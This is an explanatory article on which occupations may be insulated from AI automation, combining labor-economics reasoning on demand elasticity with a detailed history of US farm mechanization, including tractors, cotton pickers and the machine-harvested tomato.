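# Which occupations are insulated from automation by advanced AI

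## What it means for a job to be insulated, and which jobs are said to be

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people did before. For most of its history, it meant machinery for farms and factories. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, worry about automation has shifted to AI, meaning software that writes, programs and advises, and that increasingly steers robots. Many people now want to know which occupations AI will not automate. In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). When YouGov (2026) polled Americans that spring, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 41% of those in work thought it would do so in their own industry.

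People usually name plumbers, farmers, nurses, cooks and judges as safe from automation, and sometimes the people who build AI. Whether these guesses are right depends partly on what "safe" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Tasks, occupations and exposure

An occupation is a category of jobs in which people do much the same work, such as electrician or registered nurse. A task is one piece of that work, such as wiring a socket or drawing blood. Machines usually take over individual tasks before whole occupations. Mary Culler, president of Ford Philanthropy, gives the example of an auto technician who may leave more of the diagnosis to AI but still have to do the repair by hand (Fore, 2026, *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’*).

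Speeding up one task also raises an occupation's output by less than the gain in that task's speed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and works through a case in which better technology raises output from 10 reports to about 13.3. The same number results if a report takes equal time for research and for writing, and AI halves the research time but leaves the writing time unchanged. Each report then takes three quarters as long as before, so the worker produces a third more.

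Researchers often start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* gives the example of a teacher grading homework. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. The Inquirer's examples of failed predictions include cash machines eliminating bank tellers and early AI eliminating radiologists. Low exposure doesn't guarantee that a job is safe either, since it means only that current AI is poorly suited to the occupation's tasks. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, calls this lower exposure, "not immunity".

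Exposure does not always lead to job loss, partly because automation affects the demand for labor in two opposing ways. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises the standard account, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Demand falls as machines take over tasks (the displacement effect), but rises as output grows and new tasks appear in which people still have an advantage (the productivity effect).

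### Three senses of "insulated"

Calling an occupation insulated can mean that machines cannot do its main tasks at competitive cost. A robot that can lay bricks, but only at three times a bricklayer's wage, does not yet threaten the bricklayer's job. It can also mean that the number of people in the occupation stays about the same or grows, or that their pay is protected.

The number of jobs in an occupation can grow even when its tasks are not insulated from automation. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, followed the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries and found that jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more before they began to fall. While textile jobs were growing, machines were taking over the workers' tasks.

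House cleaning could be insulated from machines and still pay less. Suppose no machine can clean a whole house, and office workers who have lost their jobs become cleaners. The number of cleaners may rise, but competition from the newcomers would lower pay. This entry of displaced workers into an occupation that machines have not reached is called crowding.

Job numbers also don't always show what happens to individual workers. The Inquirer describes research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on telephone switchboard operating, once one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators replaced by automatic exchanges were far more likely than their peers to end up in lower-paid work or never work again. Within years, secretarial and restaurant jobs had opened up for young women, so the next generation did better than the displaced operators.

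### How productivity changes the number of jobs

A short formula shows why better machines sometimes add jobs and sometimes destroy them. Suppose that output per worker rises to A times its old level, and that competition brings the price down in step, to 1/A of what it was. How much more people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Sales grow to A^e times their old level. Since each worker now produces A times as much, employers need A^e ÷ A as many workers, so

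employment changes by a factor of A^(e − 1).

If a machine doubles output per worker and the price halves, the effect on employment depends on e, the price elasticity of demand. If e is 0.3, people buy only about 23% more of the product, and employment falls to 2^(−0.7), or about 62% of its old level. If e is 1.5, they buy nearly three times as much, and employment rises to 2^0.5, or about 141%. If e is exactly 1, employment stays the same.

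Growth in population and income changes the result. For example, population might grow by 20% and income per head by 50% over the same period. If people spend little of their extra money on a product, so that 1% more income raises purchases by 0.2%, demand would grow by a further 30%. With e at 0.3, employment would still end up 20% lower. If people want much more of a product as they get richer, so that 1% more income raises purchases by 1.2%, demand would nearly double, and with the same e employment would end up 20% higher. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, uses cars and fridges as examples of the first kind of product and health care as an example of the second.

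The elasticity of demand also changes over time. Bessen attributes the long rise and later fall of factory jobs to demand that was very elastic at first and then became satiated. An industry can therefore add workers for decades as it automates, then start to lose them even though the kind of machine hasn't changed.

The formula also assumes that people fill the new positions. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption and simulates a labor market where AI systems compete with people for work. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounted for more of the lost jobs than layoffs did. With elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. The two models differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but the simple formula predicts job growth at 1.5, so an elasticity just above 1 seems to offer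 workers little protection if AI can also take the new jobs. If machines do every task in an occupation, demand for the product no longer helps its workers.

### The popular guesses

Skilled trades are the jobs most often said to be insulated from AI. Day reported in *What the Data Say* in early 2026 that 76% of Americans in a Harris Poll thought jobs relying on hands-on or trade skills were less likely than other work to be replaced by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of the field, gave the usual reason on a podcast in June 2025. According to NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton, Godfather of AI, Warns*, he said "a good bet would be to be a plumber" because it would be a long time before AI was as good as people at physical manipulation.

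Executives tend to give a different reason. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2025 that the world would need hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters to build AI data centers and factories. Fore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create ‘hundreds of thousands’*, points out that Nvidia's own growth depends on that construction. Linda Hubbard, who heads the workwear company Carhartt, likewise expects the need for labor to outpace any gains in productivity. Huang's and Hubbard's claims are about the number of jobs, so a slump in construction could prove them wrong even if robots never learned to do the work. A slump would not affect Hinton's claim, which is about what machines can do.

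Some people who make this guess put a time limit on it. Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, spoke of a boom in blue-collar employment over "the next five years". An electrician who answered a survey by Change Research, *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, thought his own job was safe for 10 to 20 years. Others are acting on the advice. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people leaving office work for teaching, health care and the trades, and *Job Forever* (2026), a news agency report in the Deccan Chronicle, describes young Americans turning to trade schools. If enough people enter the trades, those jobs could pay less than these students expect, even if machines still can't do them.

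Farming and other outdoor work come up nearly as often. Elon Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would take over computer work "like lightning". eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts AI ‘Tsunami’ Will Purge Desk Jobs* reports that he expected physical jobs such as cooking and farming to last far longer. Press lists such as Morris (2025), *20 jobs and careers AI is unlikely to ever touch*, add roofers, loggers and dredge operators. That list came from a Microsoft study of chatbot conversations, and Microsoft warned that it would be "a mistake" to infer job or wage losses from such data. The argument from unpredictable settings is serious, because weather, mud and uneven ground make physical work harder for robots.

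The other argument for farming is that people will always need food, but a constant need does not protect jobs. The same argument would have made farming look like the safest job in America in 1900, and most farm jobs then disappeared while people went on eating. If people buy the same amount of food whatever the price, the elasticity in the formula is near zero, and rising productivity cuts the most jobs. Job numbers are protected when people keep wanting more of a product as it gets cheaper.

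Hinton makes that better argument for health care. If doctors became five times as efficient, he said in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* (Burleigh, 2025), "we could all have five times as much health care for the same price." Taken literally, this implies an elasticity of exactly 1, which leaves the number of doctors unchanged. The number would grow only if patients wanted more than five times as much care. For nursing and personal care, the more common reason is empathy. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that people would not want a robot nurse. Registered nurses also top popular rankings such as *The Most AI-Resistant Jobs* (Scotty, 2026), a country radio station's item on jobs that are both in demand and resistant to AI.

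Cooking and hospitality are said to be insulated because they require manual work and human presence, but prominent figures disagree about this. Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, predicted in August 2026 that robots would start competing with people for some construction and hospitality tasks by the end of the decade (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026).

Judges, clergy, teachers and therapists are supposed to be safe because their work depends on trust in a person, or on someone who can answer for a decision. In a YouGov poll of Americans, 57% thought AI was worse than professionals at judging court cases, 55% at therapy and 24% at creating software. Asked about a decade from now, 52% still expected AI to be worse at judging cases and 50% at therapy. The economist Gino Gancia, in Communications of the ACM's *Will AI Take Your Job?*, expects that people will not delegate high-stakes decisions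 to machines "in the near future". Illingworth (2026), in *What jobs can AI not do?*, asked ChatGPT four times which jobs nobody should hand to it. Its answers included surgeons, judges and the accountant who signs statutory accounts, but the list was different each time.

Calling a job insulated can mean that machines will do it badly, or that people will keep it for themselves even if machines do it well, whether through licensing laws or customer preference. People often confuse these two claims. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) summarises a Harvard Business School survey that found strong resistance to automating jobs tied to trust, care and human meaning. Bill Gates goes further, wanting society to set some jobs aside for people even where AI is better and cheaper, according to TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared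 for AI upheaval* (2026). In proposing this, he concedes that human ability alone may not protect those jobs.

The guess that people who build AI are safe from automation has the least support. *Bookmark*, a note on a personal website, says Gates expected jobs in AI programming, energy and biology to survive, but does not quote him. By August 2026, he was listing software engineering among the jobs likely to be automated early.

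Each guess becomes more useful once it is definite enough to be wrong:

| Occupations | Reasons offered | A claim that evidence could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled trades | Dexterity, varied sites, licensing, a building boom | Robots cannot do the main tasks at competitive cost, and job numbers and pay hold up as newcomers arrive |
| Farming and outdoor work | Unpredictable settings, constant need for food | Machines cannot work crops as cheaply as people, and steady demand for food keeps farm jobs steady |
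| Nursing and personal care | Empathy, touch, nearly unlimited wants | Patients turn down cheaper machine care, and demand grows at least as fast as output per worker |
| Cooking and hospitality | Dexterity, human presence | Kitchens and hotels go on needing as many workers per meal or guest |
| Judges, clergy, teachers, therapists | Trust, accountability, licensing | Laws or customers keep a person in the role after machines match the quality |
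| People who build AI | Somebody has to build it | Demand for AI development grows faster than AI takes over the work |

### What kinds of evidence can test them

The fall of American farm employment is the closest thing to a completed experiment, because it covers machines, job numbers and pay over many decades. It is a limited guide to advanced AI because tractors and harvesters could not learn new tasks. Field robotics deals with robots that work in places not built for them, such as orchards, building sites and homes. Its results are direct evidence on whether machines can do the work and at what cost, but they don't measure employment, which also depends on demand.

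Exposure scores cover nearly every occupation, but they mostly measure how much a job overlaps with what software can do. They also tend to leave out demand, a criticism the research group CSEP makes of one widely shared set of scores by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Employment and wage records show numbers and pay, but AI is only one of the things that affect them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections of employment by occupation, and its old projections can be used to check how often such forecasts come true. For jobs that rest on trust, the relevant evidence is law and public preference, but people who tell a pollster they prefer a human nurse to a robot may choose differently if the human costs three times as much.

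## How mechanization cut American farm employment

In 1900, 41% of American workers worked in agriculture. That share fell to 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. These figures come from *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), written for the US Department of Agriculture. Farm output grew greatly over the same century.

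The number and size of farms hardly changed until the Second World War, according to *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (Effland and Dimitri, 2005). Then more than half of them disappeared within a few decades, and those that remained grew larger.

| Year | Share of workers in agriculture | Farms (millions) | Average farm (acres) | Share of population living on farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
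| 1900 | 41% | 5.7 | 146 | 39% |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 6.3 | 151 | 25% |
| 1945 | 16% | 5.9 | 195 | 17% |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.9 | 376 | 5% |
| 2000–02 | 1.9% | 2.1 | 441 | 1% |

### Shares and head counts

Farming's share of the workforce was already falling in the nineteenth century, even as the number of farm jobs rose. Census figures in USDA's *Farm Labor, Use of Fertilizer, Farm Expenditures, and Cash Rent* put agriculture at 71.8% of the labor force in 1820 and 31% in 1910. Over the same period, the number of farm workers grew from about 2.1 million to a peak of 11.6 million, but other kinds of work grew faster. The number of farm workers then fell to 8.8 million by 1940 and 4.1 million around 1960.

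Official sources give somewhat different percentages for the same year. For 1910, USDA gives 31%, based on people aged 10 and over, while *Farm Labor, Human Capital, and Agricultural Productivity in the United States* (Wang, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) gives 32.6%, based on people aged 14 and over. The age limit probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since USDA's table gives 1930 on both bases and the two results differ by only half a percentage point. Counts also vary by season. In 1959, the number of people at work on farms ranged from 4.7 million in January to 7.2 million in June.

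Definitions of the industry have also changed. In 2000 BLS moved landscaping and veterinary services out of agriculture and moved forestry, logging and fishing in. The net effect was to remove about 800,000 workers and lower the industry's share of the workforce from 2.5% to 1.8%, though hardly anyone had changed jobs. Wang and colleagues' figure for 2017, 1.6%, covers only farms. Such differences can distort comparisons between neighboring years, but they are small compared with the fall from a third or more of the workforce to under 2%.

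The number of self-employed and family farm workers fell by 74% between 1950 and 1990, from 7.6 million to about 2 million, and has been roughly stable since, according to The Packer's *USDA report cites rising farm labor costs but also rising productivity*.

### Reapers, tractors and combines

American farmers were already buying a lot of machinery while their numbers were growing. The horse-drawn reaper, which cut grain, and the thresher, which separated it from the chaff, both arrived in the 1830s. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Farms and Farm Structure*, the reaper greatly reduced the number of extra hands a farmer needed at harvest, and the thresher removed much of the reason to keep a hired man through the winter. Between 1870 and 1910, the real value of farm implements rose nearly sevenfold. Farm employment still grew, probably because the area in farms more than tripled between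 1850 and 1910.

Cropland stopped expanding around 1920, just as farmers were starting to adopt the tractor. The first gasoline tractors were huge and could plow and harrow but not work between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed his horses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, trace the later improvements. The mass-produced Fordson came in 1917. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could cultivate among growing crops, and it was one of the first tractors with a power takeoff, which transfers engine power to towed equipment. Rubber tires followed in 1932, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them.

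Only 3.6% of American farms had a tractor in 1920. The share rose to 23.1% in 1940, 46.9% in 1950 and 80.8% in 1969. Tractors spread most slowly in the South, where fewer than one farm in five in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee had one even in 1950. The share of farms with a tractor understates how fast tractors spread early on, because large farms bought them first. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, about 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

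Many farms used both tractors and draft animals for years. In 1940 about four fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, therefore treats the tractor's spread as two processes, one across farms and one across the kinds of work a tractor could do.

USDA estimated that in 1944 the tractor saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of caring for draft animals, compared with 1917–21. Nearly half of the saving came from having fewer animals to care for. After 1944 the tractor's effect is hard to separate from that of the harvesting machines it pulled. Olmstead and Rhode calculated how many more hours the major field crops of 1959 would have taken at 1944 rates, then assumed that the tractor accounted for three quarters of the saving before harvest and none of the saving at harvest.

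Together with a further drop in animal care, this adds 1.74 billion hours, for a total of 3.44 billion hours a year by 1960. At 2,000 hours per worker, that is 1.72 million workers, or 27.3% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Olmstead and Rhode regard this as a lower bound, but even their more generous assumptions would raise it only to about a third, leaving most of the decline to other causes.

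The combine, which merges the reaper and the thresher into one machine, was one cause of the decline in farm employment. The first commercial models, in the 1880s, suited only the large ranches of the West, and some needed forty or more animals to pull them. Smaller, more versatile models spread later, and the number of combines grew from 4,000 in 1920 to 190,000 in 1940. Combines harvested about half of the country's wheat acreage by the late 1930s and almost 95% by 1950.

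Milking machines reached the market in 1905 but spread slowly, partly because many farms had no electricity. Just before the Second World War, farmers still milked perhaps 90% of cows by hand. By the mid-1960s, machines milked nearly all cows in commercial dairies. Machine harvesting of cotton and tomatoes became routine only in the late 1960s.

### Why the tractor took decades

The slow spread of the tractor puzzled economists because price does not explain the delay. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s, yet farmers bought far more in the later period. Researchers had usually blamed obstacles such as a shortage of credit or uncertainty about crop prices.

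*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, models the spread of tractors without obstacles to adoption. Farmers can rent whatever they need and each year choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model closely reproduces the tractor's slow spread.

American farmers switched from horses to tractors gradually for two main reasons. First, tractors kept improving, so they were less useful to a farmer in 1925 than in 1950. Second, real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Farming with horses takes a lot of labor, so it could compete with tractors as long as wages were low. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level in their model, it produced about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s than farmers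 actually had. When they held tractor quality at its 1910 level, the model produced far too few tractors in every decade.

The fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks because Manuelli and Seshadri adjusted farm productivity in the model so that output would match the record. The finding about wages is still believable. Low pay protected some farm jobs in the 1930s by making the tractor a worse investment, and it can insulate other occupations from machines in the same way.

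### Seeds and chemicals

Better seeds and chemicals also reduced the labor needed per bushel without taking over any task from a person, because a field that yields twice as much corn doesn't take twice as much work. Purchases of fertilizer nutrients doubled between 1910 and 1940, then rose eightfold over the next thirty years. Plant breeders developed varieties that responded well to fertilizer, such as hybrid corn, and their advances also made mechanization easier.

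Hybrid corn spread much faster than the tractor. Manuelli and Seshadri cite estimates that hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. A farmer could plant new seed without replacing his horses or buying out a neighbor. Tractor buyers often reorganized the whole farm. In one early survey of the Dakotas, 44% of them added land, an average of 139 acres each. A new technology seems to spread much more slowly when adopting it requires many other changes.

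### Why demand for food did not save the jobs

The best data cover 1948 to 2017. According to Wang and colleagues, farm output rose by 187% over that period. Hired workers' hours fell from 5.9 billion to 1.6 billion a year, and those of farmers and their families fell from 13.5 billion to about 1.7 billion. Total hours fell by 83%, from 19.4 billion to 3.3 billion, so output per hour in 2017 was about 17 times its 1948 level.

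Some of that gain came from changes in the workforce, including more schooling. People with less than nine years of schooling worked nearly three quarters of all farm hours in 1950 and 17% in 2017. After adjusting for education and similar changes, Wang and colleagues find that output per hour grew about 12-fold. The hours also exclude crews hired through contractors, so human labor probably fell by a little less than 83%.

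To keep farm hours at their 1948 level, farmers would have had to sell 17 times as much as they did that year. The American population slightly more than doubled over the period, so sales per American would have had to rise more than sevenfold. They rose by about 30%, and some of the extra food went abroad.

The elasticity formula from the previous section, A^(e − 1), gives an estimate of how much demand for food responded to lower prices. Output per hour rose 17-fold (A = 17) and hours fell to 0.17 of their old level, which gives a price elasticity e of about 0.37. This estimate is too high because it attributes all the growth in sales to cheaper food, when most of it came from population growth. Counting only the 30% rise in sales per person gives an e of about 0.09.

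But the formula also assumes that prices fall as fast as labor per unit of output, and farm prices couldn't have done so because farmers had to pay for the machines, fuel and chemicals that replaced labor. Wang and colleagues find that total inputs stayed flat while output nearly tripled. If prices had fallen only as fast as total inputs per unit of output, e would be about 0.25. None of these figures is a proper estimate of elasticity, since incomes and exports changed too, but all are far below the break-even value of 1.

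Demand for food did not grow enough to offset the labor that mechanization saved. One reason is Engel's law, the finding that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Another is that lower farm prices reduce shop prices only slightly, because farmers receive only part of what shoppers pay. Their share of consumer spending on food has fallen from about 50% in 1913 to about 20%, as packagers, truckers and fast food chains took more of it. At 20%, halving the farm price would lower the shop price by only a tenth. Some of the jobs lost in farming reappeared in these other businesses, but this helps only the farm workers who can get them.

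Federal policy did not keep people on farms either. From 1933 the government supported the prices of certain crops and limited how much farmers could grow. It began to rely more on direct income payments in 1965 and ended the supply limits in 1996. Dimitri and colleagues note that support prices peaked in the 1940s and 1950s, when millions of people were leaving. More might have left without the supports, though nobody can observe that. But the support depended on what a farmer grew, so he could collect it and still replace his workers with machines. The programs also made it less risky to depend on one or two crops, which encouraged farms to specialize.

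### Did machines push workers out, or did cities pull them?

Farm jobs could have disappeared because machines made workers unnecessary, or because better pay elsewhere drew workers away and farmers bought machines to replace them. Economists call the first explanation labor push and the second labor pull. Under labor pull, mechanization was partly a response to workers leaving, so farm history would be weaker evidence of what happens when a machine simply takes over people's work.

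Productivity growth in factories and productivity growth on farms are hard to tell apart as causes, because both lower farming's share of jobs and raise wages. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2009), in *Structural Change out of Agriculture*, looked at prices instead. Manufactured goods should get cheaper relative to food if productivity grows faster in factories, and more expensive if it grows faster on farms.

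In the United States, manufactured goods became steadily cheaper relative to farm goods from the early nineteenth century until 1918. The relative price then fluctuated until the end of the Second World War, after which farm goods became relatively cheaper. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke conclude that the main force moving workers off farms was the pull of rising manufacturing productivity before the First World War and the push of rising farm productivity after the Second. This is consistent with estimates that efficiency in the use of all inputs grew by 1.7% a year on farms and 1.4% elsewhere from 1948 to 2002, whereas it had previously grown faster outside farming. The later version of their paper, *Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (2011), covers 12 industrialized countries and finds that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960.

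The price test has an acknowledged weakness. Even if productivity grew equally fast in both sectors, food would become relatively cheaper, because people who get richer want more manufactured goods but not much more food. A small fall in the relative price of food therefore doesn't prove push. Cutting government price supports also lowers farm prices, which makes the test harder to interpret.

Manuelli and Seshadri also favor the view that machines pushed workers off farms in the period up to 1960, because their model of farmers replacing labor with tractors captures most of the movement off the land. But their model takes the rise in farm wages after 1940 as given. If wages rose because factories were hiring, then factory jobs caused much of the switch to tractors. The pay gap is consistent with that explanation, since a full-time farm employee earned about 55% of the national average in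 1948 and still only 57% in 2017. Both forces were probably at work after 1940, with city jobs making farm labor expensive and machines letting farmers do without it.

The Great Depression is the best evidence that city jobs had been drawing workers off farms. Between 1931 and 1933, when those jobs were disappearing, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them. Farm wages collapsed in the same years, in large part because crop prices fell, but crowding from the newcomers probably lowered wages further, even though the mechanization of farm work had only begun.

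### What happened to the people

The number of Americans living on farms stayed between 30.5 and 32.5 million from 1910 to 1940. More than 15 million people left the farm sector between 1945 and 1960, and fewer than 5 million remained by 2000.

An occupation can shrink because its workers leave or because young people stop joining. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021) measured both in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, using census and survey data on men aged 25 to 59 in dozens of countries. They tracked how many members of each birth cohort quit farming over time and compared each cohort with younger ones in the same year. After allowing for age, differences between cohorts accounted for about 40% of the movement out of agriculture, and changes that affected every cohort accounted for the rest.

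That is an average across rich and poor countries, so the American split may have been different. But the share of American farm operators under 35 fell from 29% in 1910 to 8% in 1997, which suggests that young people stayed away from farming.

Porzio and colleagues think schooling explains much of the difference between cohorts. Where reforms kept children in school longer, those children were less likely to farm as adults. When the model also allows prices and wages to adjust, the effect shrinks by about half, to around 20% of the total decline. The economist Budi-Ors notes that older workers may also find it harder to switch when jobs open up elsewhere, and points to families moving from the country to the city as another possible factor.

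People who stayed in farming often did well, though not always from farm income. By 2002 the average farm household's income was nearly $8,000 above the national average, and 93% of farm households had income from off-farm work.

Farm employment fell far more abruptly among people with the least property than in the country as a whole. Southern sharecroppers farmed a landowner's plot in return for part of the crop, and had no land to sell when the owner no longer needed them. As tractors and then cotton pickers spread, and as cotton acreage shrank, the number of Southern sharecroppers fell from 776,000 in 1930 to 121,000 in 1959. The number of nonwhite tenant farmers fell from 718,000 in 1920 to 86,000 in 1959, and by 1997 there were about 7,000 in the whole country. These counts cover only the people who remained, so they don't show how the families who left fared. Heinicke and Grove write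 in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* that the South's rural labor force had largely left by 1970, and that African Americans in particular left the cotton fields.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about demand carries over best to other occupations. Farm employment fell because demand for farm products did not grow as fast as each worker's output. Employment in plumbing and nursing would likewise depend on whether customers bought several times as much if each worker could do several times as much. Farm history is also evidence against the idea that working outdoors in itself protects a job from automation, since tractors and combines worked in mud and bad weather, though mostly on crops grown in large fields.

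The link between wages and mechanization should also apply to the trades. If displaced office workers crowd into them and pay falls, the jobs would be worse but would last longer, because employers would have less reason to buy robots.

AI may cut employment in an occupation faster than mechanization cut farm employment. Suppose people spend 40 years in an occupation and their ages are evenly spread. If nobody new joined, retirement would halve the workforce in 20 years. American farm employment fell by 54% between 1940 and 1960, so even in one of its steepest declines, retirement and a lack of recruits could in principle have accounted for nearly all of the loss. In practice, young people still joined, and many farmers left in mid-career. But if AI halved an occupation's workforce in five years, only about one worker in eight would have reached retirement, and most of the others who left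 would have to find new work.

AI could plausibly spread that fast in some jobs. Farmers had to buy tractors one at a time, and a tractor didn't gain new capabilities after purchase, whereas a software company can improve its product for all its customers at once. In that respect AI software is more like hybrid corn than the tractor, at least where an employer can adopt it without reorganizing the business. Robots are closer to the tractor because somebody has to build and pay for each one.

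The other big difference is that workers displaced by AI may have fewer places to go. USDA's census figures imply that the labor force outside farming grew by about 21 million between 1940 and 1960, more than four times the number of farm workers lost. Tractors could not do those new jobs, but AI might be able to do many of the jobs it helps to create, as in the simulation described in the previous section. If AI reduces hiring across many industries at once, displaced workers could face conditions closer to those of 1932, when other jobs were scarce, than to those of 1950.

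## Why machines replaced hand labor in some crops and not others

By 1950, combines harvested nearly all American wheat, while people still picked most cotton and canning tomatoes by hand. Twenty years later, machines had replaced hand picking in both crops, but people still harvested strawberries, fresh apples and lettuce by hand, as they mostly do today.

These differences make a rough natural experiment. In the mid-1950s, tomato pickers and strawberry pickers in California did similar work, and no machine on sale could do either job. Within fifteen years, machines had replaced the tomato pickers but not the strawberry pickers. The difference came from the crops and what growers could do to change them, and the pickers' skills don't seem to explain it.

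### The cotton picker

Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* dates the first patents for harvesting cotton to 1850 and counts more than 1,800 over the next hundred years. Cotton is harder to harvest than wheat because the bolls, the pods that hold the fiber, open at different times on the same plant. A picker has to take the fiber from the open bolls without taking leaves or green bolls.

Inventors repeatedly tried to pick cotton by suction. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* traces such designs back to 1859. When the tractor maker International Harvester began field trials in 1922, its engineers tried a machine like a vacuum cleaner, with tubes that workers held up to the bolls. Even if such a machine had worked well, it could have saved only a limited amount of labor, because workers still had to aim the tubes.

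The cotton pickers that succeeded used rotating spindles, which catch the fiber and twist it out of the open boll. John Rust showed his machine to the public at Stoneville, Mississippi, in 1936. A newspaper in the state capital wanted it sunk in the Mississippi River because people feared it would cause mass unemployment, according to Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention*. International Harvester built a working picker in 1943. By 1969 machines harvested 96% of the American crop, according to a company manager quoted in Invention & Technology's *Farmall Tractor*.

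Growers also had to change their fields. Long rows, even spacing and clean ground matter little when people pick by hand, so growers had little reason to provide them before. The machine left more cotton behind in a badly prepared field, and the cotton it picked reached the gin damp, tangled and full of trash. Farmers changed how they managed the crop before harvest, and gin operators adapted to handle dirtier cotton.

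Many cotton pickers had left before there was a machine to replace them. Defense jobs in the North drew Black sharecroppers away during both world wars, and the South's rural Black population fell by 21% between 1940 and 1950. Growers short of pickers were asking for a machine, so the pull of jobs elsewhere contributed to mechanization in cotton too.

### The tomato bred for a machine

Harvesting canning tomatoes by machine required a bigger change, a new kind of plant. Crews used to pick each field several times as the fruit ripened (Miyao and Hartsough 2010). The machine cuts down the whole plant, so it gets only one pass, and with the old varieties much of the fruit would have been green or crushed.

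Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began developing a tomato that machines could harvest in 1942. He selected plants whose fruit ripened all at once, came off the vine easily and survived rough handling. The engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him seven years later to design the harvester. In the late 1950s, their colleague Steven Sluka added a device that separated the tomatoes from the vines, a key improvement according to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*. The Blackwelder company had released a commercial machine by 1961 and recommended the VF145 tomato for it.

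The harvester cut the plants at soil level, lifted them and shook the fruit loose. It could not separate ripe fruit from green, but Hanna's plants had made most of this sorting unnecessary. About a dozen people rode on the machine and threw out green tomatoes and clods of dirt.

Growers then switched quickly. The figures below come from *Contradictory Impacts*, by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, and a history by de la Peña (2013). The upper figure for 1965 is from *Processing Tomato Production*, by California's agriculture department (CDFA).

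| Year | Harvesters in California | Machine-harvested share of the crop |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | about 60 | 1% |
| 1965 | 250 | 20–25% |
| 1966 | 512 | 70% |
| 1968 | over 1,450 | 95% |
| 1970 | | 99.9% |

In 1963, tomato picking would have looked like a safe job to anyone judging by what machines were doing at the time. Breeders and engineers had taken about twenty years to develop a suitable plant and machine, but growers took only about five to adopt them. Tomatoes are an annual crop, so a grower could plant the new variety the next spring.

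*The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman 2012) attributes the research to the expected end of the Bracero Program, which brought Mexican guest workers to American farms. But Hanna started work in 1942, the year the program began, so the program's end better explains why farmers rushed to buy the machines than why the machines were invented.

Picking a ton of tomatoes by hand took 5.3 hours of labor. The first mechanical harvesters cut this to 2.9 hours, and later ones to 0.4. California's output grew fourfold, from 3 million tons in 1965 to about 12 million in 2010, partly because the state took over production from elsewhere. Harvesting the 1965 crop entirely by hand would have taken about 16 million hours. At 0.4 hours a ton, the 2010 crop took fewer than 5 million. Demand would have had to grow 13-fold to keep the old amount of harvest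 work.

The first machines created jobs for sorters, but most of these jobs lasted only about a decade. In the mid-1970s, manufacturers added electronic sensors that recognized ripe tomatoes by color and blew the others away with jets of air. *No Hands Touch the Land*, an account from the time in the activist magazine Science for the People, says that the sensors replaced 5,000 sorters in the 1976 harvest and cut crews from 20 people to 5. Sorters who still found work earned 25 cents an hour less.

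The harvester also changed where tomatoes grew. It needed flat land and steady irrigation, so production moved from the small fields around Sacramento to the country near Fresno, and small growers dropped out. In the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states, family farms grew canning tomatoes on fields too small to justify a machine that could cover about 100 acres a season. Hand picking was often still cheaper there, but pickers lost their jobs anyway because much of the crop moved to California. The state's share of national tonnage rose from 69% in 1965 to 96% in 2010. A machine can eliminate jobs even in places where it isn't worth using, if customers can buy the same product elsewhere.

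The product also did not have to stay as good. UC Davis, in its own account of the invention, calls the new hybrid "comparatively tasteless", but canneries bought it anyway.

### What growers did when the guest workers left

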